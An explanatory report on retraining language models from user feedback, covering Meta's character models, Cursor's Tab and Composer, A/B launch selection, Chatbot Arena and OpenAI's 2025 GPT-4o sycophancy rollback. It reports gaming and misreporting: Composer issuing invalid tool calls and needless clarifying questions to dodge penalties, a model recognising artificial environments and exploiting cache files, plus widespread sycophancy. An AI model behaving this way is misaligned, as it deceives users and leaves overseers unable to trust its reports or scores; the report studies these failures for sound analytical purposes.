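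Wolf and colleagues tested four such rounds on a small language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model judged new responses to 1,000 instructions in place of human raters. The best method trained each new reward model on all the data so far and restarted the policy from the original supervised model. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats did worse than the starting model. By the fourth round, policies at similar distances did better than the starting model, though some over-optimization remained. Most methods improved little after the third round.

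Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse. These policies over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses had become less varied, so later rounds had less to select from. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimized most didn't recover.

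The simulated rater scored every response by the same standard, so new data could show what the previous reward model had overrated. Live ratings can show this only for responses that users dislike, such as a goodbye in the middle of a conversation. If users reward flattery, they will rate it highly again in each new batch, so restarting from the original model is a better safeguard than collecting more ratings.

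## Retraining in batches and retraining every few hours

A company that trains on user feedback has to decide how long to collect it before releasing the next version. Meta released new models for its AI characters every three to six weeks. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released new versions of one of its models as often as every five hours. The interval affects how old the training data are, how much the model changes in each update, and how long anyone has to inspect the new version before users get it.

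### Meta's cycle from traffic to release

Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's characters. Meta developed the first seven before the product's public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight, V8 to V15, between August 2024 and March 2025.

Each cycle began with conversations between the public and the characters on Meta's apps, and between the latest model and contractors, researchers and content specialists on an internal platform. Meta filtered the conversations for privacy and safety and gave a sample to trained annotators, who ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones. Some annotators also chatted with the characters and made mild attempts to get them to break character.

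Meta then trained two kinds of reward model on the rankings. The first scores each reply separately, and Meta used it for reinforcement learning. The second compares two replies and picks the better one. Meta used it only to evaluate candidate versions, because a reply that exploits an error in the first might not exploit one in the second.

The new version started as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Meta first trained it to imitate good replies, many of which came from rejection sampling. For each recent prompt, Meta generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward-model score if that score passed a threshold. Meta then trained the model briefly on preference pairs, mostly to fix urgent problems with safety and style, and used reinforcement learning to raise its reward-model scores. Staff compared candidate versions on benchmarks, reward-model win rates and the frequency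 of faults such as false refusals. They then ran a one-week A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm.

Each new version starts from Llama 3.1, not from its predecessor's weights. Restarting from the original model was also the best method in the simulations by Wolf and colleagues. Earlier versions still influence later ones through the data, since the new model imitates replies that earlier models wrote. Meta's KL penalty is looser than one with a fixed reference model, because its reference is a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and so follows the policy during training.

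### What the eight releases achieved

Meta reports two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week when a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, apparently counted in messages, among users who were active at all. The win rates measure how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's.

| Version | Days since the last | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
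|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 28 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | 23 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | 19 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | 25 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | 31 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | 41 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | 40 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | 39 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved at least one measure by more than chance would explain. If all the changes compounded, depth would have risen by about 74% and breadth by about 21%. Those totals are probably too high, because each test lasted only a week and some users may have been responding to novelty. New features also contributed to the gains. V9 let users ask a character for pictures, which accounts for its whole gain in breadth. In V10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues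 call the main cause of that version's gain.

The win rates also give a rough idea of how much selection took place. Against a single reply from the old model, best-of-n sampling wins about n times for every loss, so V11's 66.5% corresponds to best-of-2. Multiplying the odds for all eight releases gives 41, or 17 without V12. By this measure, nine months of releases amounted to best-of-41 selection, a KL divergence of at most 2.7 nats. Meta retrained its reward models along the way, so selection for any one of them was probably weaker. The model could still have moved further than this in total, because reinforcement learning tends to produce more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score.

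### What went wrong with V12

V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy toward replies that the reward model for user traffic couldn't score reliably. The measured decline in depth was small and barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%. But V12 was clearly less successful than the versions before and after it, which each raised depth by more than 18%.

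Emojis are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Nie and colleagues report that emoji use spiked in both V11 and V12, and V11 was one of the most successful versions.

V12's failure led to the rule that a new version should win no more than 65% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues write that the next three versions stayed within this limit, but in their own results V14 won 68.1% on user traffic. Before the rule existed, V11 also exceeded 65% on user traffic, and V10 did on internal traffic. The limit would therefore have flagged four of the eight releases, three of which raised engagement. Elsewhere the paper describes the limit as below 70%, which only V12 failed to meet, though a single failure is a poor basis for choosing a threshold.

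The gap between the two win rates is a more convincing warning. It was 27 percentage points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other release. Meta calculates these win rates offline, so the team could have seen the gap before the A/B test began. The monthly cycle left plenty of time to check, but nobody had yet decided which results would be reason to stop a release. After V12 disappointed, the next version took 41 days, the longest wait in the series.

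Meta had also trained models to predict whether an ordinary user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, those predictions agreed closely with the main reward model, and their scores trended upward from V7 to V12, so they did not clearly indicate a problem with V12. Because of V12's failure and the biases in these user signals, Meta kept the predictions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidates for rejection sampling.

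Rejection sampling limits how much pressure the scores can exert. Picking the best of eight candidates can make any given reply at most eight times as common among the selected examples as in the model's original output, not counting the effect of the threshold that removes the weakest prompts. Reinforcement learning applies the scores again at every step, to a policy that has already moved toward high-scoring replies.

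### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Between September and December 2024, Meta's annotators delivered four batches of comparisons. Nie and colleagues trained a new reward model after each batch and also tested it on later batches. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for finished conversations and the second is for conversations that annotators held with the characters.

| Newest data in training | Accuracy on that batch | Accuracy on the next batch |
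|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% |
| October 18 | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% |
| November 18 | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |

On new interactive conversations, the reward models were hardly better than chance (50%). Adding each new batch to the training data restored their accuracy without hurting it on older batches.

However, accuracy didn't keep falling as the model aged. The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three batches of finished conversations. A gradual change in people's preferences would have produced a gradual decline. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch has fairly distinct patterns. Similar examples within a batch might also have inflated the figures in the middle column.

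On either schedule, reinforcement learning depends on the reward model's accuracy on replies that nobody has judged yet, because training makes the policy produce more of them. An accuracy of 55% can be enough for progress if the errors are random. But when the errors favor a particular kind of reply, the policy will produce more of it until new annotations reveal the problem, which took about a month at Meta.

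Training on older conversations also produced worse results. Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both models generated their own new replies during training, so only the conversations leading up to those replies were old.

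One likely reason is that the policy copies the style of earlier turns. Meta found this in the experiment where emoji use more than doubled although the reward model couldn't see emojis. In conversations from live traffic, an earlier version of the model wrote those turns, so the next version can pick up its habits even if no user rated them. Meta also found stock phrases such as "OMG" (4.1% of replies) and "mind blown" (3.2%). The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from training examples and prompts, which reduced their use in live traffic by 60%.

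### Cursor Tab and the value of fresh data

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes a much faster cycle. Tab, the autocomplete in Cursor's editor, handles over 400 million requests a day. The user either accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

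0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns the most by showing suggestions only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also considers the size of the suggestion and other factors.

To raise the average reward J, Cursor relies on the policy gradient theorem, which says that

∇J = average of R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model suggests, R is the reward, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's weights. Each accepted suggestion shifts the weights to make that suggestion more likely, and each rejected one shifts them to make it less likely.

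The average has to be over suggestions from the model being trained, known as on-policy data. Once Cursor updates the model, the data it has already collected come from an older version, so it releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before the next update. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab would receive 25 to 33 million requests in that time, though it shows suggestions for only some of them.

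A developer can correct for older data by giving more weight to responses that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one was. But if the two policies are K nats apart, n reweighted responses are worth at most n/e^K fresh ones. The data keeps at most 90% of its value at 0.1 nats, at most 37% at 1 nat, and less than 1% at 5 nats. Small, frequent updates therefore preserve most of the data's value. A company that moves its model several nats between releases can't learn much this way from reactions to the old version, so it needs a reward model to score new responses. Cursor's approach with Tab avoids a reward model's errors but relies on users' judgments, which are noisy.

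Part of the noise comes from showing each user only one response. The reward for a Tab suggestion depends partly on how hard the code was and how distracted the programmer was, and there are no other responses to the same prompt to compare it with. With on-policy data, these influences don't bias the average update, but they make each update less reliable.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce Tab's method. The team used a low learning rate and a limit on the size of each update to keep the model from losing existing abilities. It used no KL penalty and no reward model trained on preferences. Because the team lacked enough real users, another language model judged the suggestions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 after training, while a related 32-billion-parameter model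 scored 6.5. The same judge apparently supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so some of that gain may come from fitting that judge's scoring rather than from writing better code.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported using a similar method for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so users react to a longer piece of work than a single suggestion.

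In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and runs the new checkpoint through automated tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users. The process takes about five hours.

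Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and say it needs large batches to make progress. If an interaction averages 50,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 5 billion tokens represent 100,000 interactions. If half of interactions end with a favorable signal, an A/B test with 100,000 interactions per arm could reliably detect a relative change of about 1.3% in that share. To detect a change of 0.1%, each arm would need 16 million interactions, or about 33 days of traffic.

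A single update may well improve the model by less than 1.3%, so Cursor probably can't tell from five hours of user data whether the update helped. The method can still work because random errors tend to cancel over successive updates, while consistent improvements add up. However, any consistent bias in the reward also adds up.

Cursor measured the results in an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, a setting that chooses a model for them. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. The post doesn't give margins of error or the number of updates that produced these gains.

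### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Composer learned two forms of reward hacking during this training, and in both it avoided a penalty by not finishing the task. Composer can act in the editor only through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so such an example could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail.

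Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an average reward of −0.4. A broken call always earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

In the second hack, Composer began putting off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage further questions, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Staff were monitoring that share, noticed the decline, and changed the reward to stabilize it.

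Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. Neither signal says much about whether a particular question was useful.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to use that option, so learning it was useful rather than a hack. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Accepted suggestions per request therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

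### Whether live users expose hacks sooner

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react badly, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

Neither of Composer's hacks fully supports this. Broken calls and needless questions may have annoyed users, but the reward didn't reflect that annoyance, so the behavior spread. Cursor caught the second hack during live use only because someone was separately tracking how often the model edited code. If users enjoyed a hack, such as flattery, their reactions would make the problem worse.

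Monitoring can also find hacks in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports two hacks that Cursor found with AI monitoring tools on artificial coding tasks, where the model had to rebuild deleted features. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives simpler examples. The model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct such habits.

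Training on real sessions gives a model less opportunity to learn behavior that appears only in tests, an advantage that monitoring can't provide. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says the model can sometimes tell that it is in an artificial environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

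Live training adds fresh judgments from users, but a developer can get on-policy responses without it. Most of Composer 2's reinforcement learning used simulated coding sessions, and Cursor kept the data fresh by updating the model's weights even while an attempt was in progress. Meta's models also generated their own replies during reinforcement learning.

How much warning a company gets depends on how fast a hack spreads. If a behavior starts in 0.1% of responses and its odds grow by 10% with each five-hour update, it reaches 1% of responses after about 5 days and half of them after about 15. A team that noticed it at 1% would have about ten days to respond before it reached half, and could withdraw the latest checkpoint within hours. In a monthly cycle, the same growth could happen within one training run. Staff would have time to read examples before users saw the behavior, but anything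 they missed would arrive all at once and might stay for weeks.

### Small updates that add up

A five-hour update will usually change the model much less than a monthly one, but 144 of them fit into 30 days. Updates that favor the same kind of response compound like rounds of best-of-n sampling. The first row below uses V11's win rate, and the other rows use invented ones.

| Schedule | How often a new version's response beats the old one's | Total selection after 30 days |
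|---|---|---|
| One monthly update | 66.5% | best-of-2 |
| Every five hours | 50.1% | best-of-1.8 |
| Every five hours | 50.5% | best-of-18 |
| Every five hours | 51% | best-of-320 |

A win rate of 51% would look harmless, and an evaluator would need about 20,000 comparisons to distinguish it reliably from a tie. Detecting a win rate of 50.1% would take far more. Meta's 65% limit would therefore be useless for a company that updated its model every few hours, unless the company also compared each checkpoint with one from several weeks earlier. Fixed tests such as CursorBench also allow comparisons over longer periods, but only for the behaviors they cover.

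Cursor hasn't published win rates between checkpoints. Users' reactions improved by 2% to 3%, which suggests that the total change in directions users cared about was far smaller than in the last row, although other behaviors may have changed more. The total pressure depends on how far each update moves the model and how consistently the updates move it in the same direction, not only on how often they happen.

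### Longer tasks and later models

A fast cycle also favors feedback that arrives quickly. In March 2026, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected this to change as agents took on longer tasks and users checked on them only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. If a task takes ten hours, a five-hour cycle will have replaced the model twice before the user judges the result. A company could wait longer between updates, accept older data, or train on some early sign of success. Meta's measure of retention takes even longer, 8 to 14 days, which is enough time for 38 to 67 updates on a five-hour cycle.

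Cursor's later announcements emphasize other kinds of training. The Composer 2.5 announcement describes 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2 had and doesn't mention the five-hour cycle. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) presents a model developed with SpaceXAI, whose training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them developers' interactions with agents. That is still training on live use, but in a large batch, and the announcement doesn't specify whether users' reactions affected which interactions the model learned from. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted toward problems that take many hours.

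SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in December, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). It isn't clear whether the five-hour retraining cycle continues.

Few other developers have described anything as fast for a language model. OpenAI continuously trains the router that chooses between its models, but it updated GPT‑4o only about every ten weeks. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most providers trained on fixed datasets or on the work of paid annotators, and released new models every few months. Much of the public evidence on fast cycles therefore comes from one company and one kind of work. In that work, a user's decision to keep an edit is a fairly good sign that the edit was useful.

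### The comparison with recommender systems

Systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements have used rapid feedback for much longer, and their developers often retrain them daily or continuously. A user may watch dozens of videos in an hour, and each one produces a watch time, so the video recommender OneRec‑V2 did not need a reward model.

Among language models, Tab is the closest equivalent to a recommender. Its suggestions are short, users accept or reject each one within seconds, and there is enough of this feedback to support an update every two hours. Composer is less similar because one judgment covers many steps, and a general chatbot is less similar still. Recommenders show that very frequent updates are practical when feedback is this plentiful, but they choose from items that already exist. If users reward sensational videos, the system can show only those already made,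 at least until creators respond to the demand. A language model writes its own responses, so training can lead it to produce kinds of text that no user has seen or rated.

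## A/B tests and human review before release

Before releasing an update to everyone, a developer usually has to choose among several candidates. That choice also exerts optimization pressure, because the candidate that does best with test users is the most likely to ship.

### Choosing among finished models

Picking one of ten candidates supplies at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information. Training involves far more selection. Meta's training run with heart reactions involved 1.28 million best-of-4 choices, each supplying at most 2 bits, for a maximum of about 2.6 million bits.

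A launch decision can still matter a great deal. Training has already changed each candidate's behavior from the last version, perhaps in different ways, and the decision determines which whole set of changes users get. It can also select for outcomes that are hard to use as a training reward, such as whether someone comes back the next day, because in an A/B test the company only has to count how many users of each candidate came back.

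Suppose ten candidate models differ in how much they flatter users, and flattery correlates at 0.5 with the share of users who return. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The candidate with the highest return rate will therefore be, on average, 0.77 standard deviations (0.5 × 1.54) more flattering than a typical one. If the company always ships that candidate, and each new set of candidates varies as much as the last and centers on the previous winner, five releases add about 3.8 standard deviations of flattery, even if nobody at the company wanted more.

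Random error makes the winner look better than it is. If ten candidates are equally good, the apparent winner scores, on average, 1.54 standard deviations of measurement error above the mean. With 1 million messages per arm and a heart rate of 0.1%, chance typically shifts each measured rate by about 3.2%, so the best of ten identical models would seem to get 4.9% more hearts than average. With 100 million messages per arm, the apparent gain would be about 0.5%.

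Luck alone doesn't push a model in any direction, since a candidate that wins by luck is a random pick. But it can make a company overestimate what its choice achieved.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers have selected among many candidate models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The site ranks models by a score based on those votes, and developers can test unreleased versions there. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers could publish the score of the variant they chose and keep the others secret.

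Choosing one of 27 models supplies up to 4.8 bits of information. If all 27 were identical, the best-scoring one would still look 2.0 standard deviations better than average by chance. The size of this advantage in leaderboard points is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated votes on a family of variants and estimated each variant's score from them. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in their main text, but about 100 points from testing ten in their summary.

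Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulation only drew scores from a normal distribution, so the gains depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. In Arena's own simulation, the highest-scoring of 50 identical models gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, chance typically shifts a score by about 6 points, and the highest of 50 scores would be about 2.25 times that far above the average, or about 14 points.

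Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the live site. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real.

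Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck, which fresh votes will correct, from real differences between variants. It argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best variant. But selection exerts pressure through those real differences. Fresh votes can confirm that Arena's voters like a variant without showing that it is better for anyone else.

*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, although users found it worse than some models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it gave the public. In this case, the pressure from votes shaped the leaderboard entry more than the public version.

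Training on the site's data can have a similarly narrow effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model.

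Arena announced a remedy for models that win by luck. If a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, the site will label the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. A company can similarly retest the winner of an A/B test on new users before a full release. This corrects for luck, but if the first users liked something harmful, the new users probably will too.

### OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update

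OpenAI's GPT‑4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company releasing a model that test users liked and then withdrawing it. In its post-mortem, OpenAI says it tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one candidate. Its reinforcement learning rewards answers for, among other things, being correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave.

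OpenAI staff then ran the candidate on fixed sets of test questions about math, coding, chat and personality, and experts talked with it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks." Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test.

The April candidate combined several changes, including ones to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The user feedback change added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

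A new signal can have this effect without outweighing the old one. Suppose 10% of the reference model's replies are flattering. Flattering replies score 2β lower than others on the primary reward and 3β higher on the thumbs reward, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. These numbers are invented, but the formula for an idealized policy then gives the following shares:

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Net reward for flattery | Flattering replies after training |
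|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2β | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5β | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5β | 15% |

In the second row, the combined reward still discourages flattery, but the model flatters users about four times as often as it would without the thumbs signal.

The candidate did well on the fixed tests, and the A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the positive test results and decided to launch.

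The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night, staff reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

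### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details that OpenAI hasn't published. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

They report that engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. In its post-mortem, OpenAI refers only to "usage patterns." A few months later, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

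The testers' concerns also seem to have been more specific than the post-mortem implies. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams concluded after the launch that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, cites people involved in training who said that researchers had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT‑4o.

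Such comparisons could exert much more pressure than occasional ratings. A million of them can supply as much information as the heart reactions to about 88 million messages, if users react as often as Meta's do. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, biases from the topic or the user's mood mostly cancel out, but a preference for flattery remains. The article doesn't say how much this data affected the April update.

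### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI used much the same kind of evidence to train the model and to approve it. Thumbs ratings were part of the reward, and the A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. A bad version that has a 20% chance of passing each of two checks will pass both only 4% of the time if the checks are independent, but 20% of the time if they are wrong about the same versions. Meta, by contrast, used annotators' judgments to shape V12 and learned from users' behavior that it was a disappointment.

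Luck is unlikely to explain HH's success in the A/B test, because even 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 5 million people, enough to measure small differences precisely. The test users probably did like HH, but that doesn't explain why so many people complained after its release.

The people who complained may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations, whereas after the launch they could compare theirs with other people's. Praise for a business plan may feel less sincere to someone who learns that ChatGPT also said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Or people may like flattery at first and then tire of it. OpenAI said in its first statement that it didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which fits this last explanation.

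The expert testers noticed a problem that the A/B results didn't show, but their judgment had no set role in the release decision. A pre-launch test for sycophancy would have given them a score to weigh against those results. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on such a test, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The case is weaker evidence about how much pressure the thumbs signal exerted. OpenAI has not published its reward weights or the A/B results, and it released several changes together. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, also blamed the launch system prompt. Since a new system prompt fixed much of the problem, the original one may have caused some of it.

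User feedback had influenced the previous version too. In its first statement, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, and doesn't suggest that this was new in April. The version it restored, a March release known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in math, science and coding, and choosing between finished models meant accepting GG's sycophancy along with them.

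### Changes to the release process

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback.

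Outsiders can check only some of this. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details. The GPT‑5 system card, published three days later, did report measurements of sycophancy. Besides the large drops in early A/B tests, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o to 0.052 for GPT‑5's main model.

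OpenAI has since expanded these tests. In an October 2025 addendum to that card, it introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. For an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI published a safety card with mental health tests and, for the first time, tests designed for users under 18. At the time of the GPT‑4o episode, it had said it produced such cards for big launches. The published material doesn't show whether any of these tests has stopped a release.

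The pressure to increase use continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman had called a "code red" and was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of longer-term projects.

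A release gate and a growth target can work against each other. A gate for sycophancy rejects candidates above some limit, but if flattery brings users back, the A/B test will still favor the most flattering of the candidates that pass. Over several releases, the model could drift up to the limit and stay there. How much this matters depends on where the company sets the limit and how well the gate measures flattery.

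### Whether later models are less sycophantic

Tests by outside researchers don't show a steady decline in sycophancy across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest money, and mentioned which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Among models released since 2024, this tendency increased slightly over time, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

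*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The rise in generation 2.5 was statistically significant but modest, and much of it came from particular models and categories of question. The difference between generations 2.0 and 3.0 was too small to distinguish from chance.

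Older tests can understate sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four recent models had sycophancy rates at or near 0% on simple probes. The paper concludes that these probes are now too easy to tell us anything about such models. On a newer test, one model still accepted the user's framing in five of ten posts where an online community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A company that used only the old probes to decide whether to release a model would approve almost any candidate.

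In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who keeps pressing for agreement over five messages. A second AI judged whether the model being tested had yielded or flattered. Across 390 scenarios, the eight models tested failed between 26% and 64% of the time. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so Conlon and Schwardmann would probably have missed most failures of this kind, because they compared models using only first replies.

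These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues chose difficult scenarios. They also didn't include GPT‑4o, so the results can't show whether models have improved since 2025. The results do show how much a system prompt can change a model's behavior without retraining. The researchers tried one prompt that told the model to put accuracy first and another that asked for both honesty and warmth. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, they counted a model as cold if it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared.

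| Model and type of failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT‑6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT‑6 Astra, cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | at most 0.9% |

Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. Still, the table suggests that a pre-release check for sycophancy alone could lead a company to release a colder model and count it as a clear improvement. The researchers also warn against using their judge as a reward model, because a model could learn to satisfy the judge's rules without becoming more honest.

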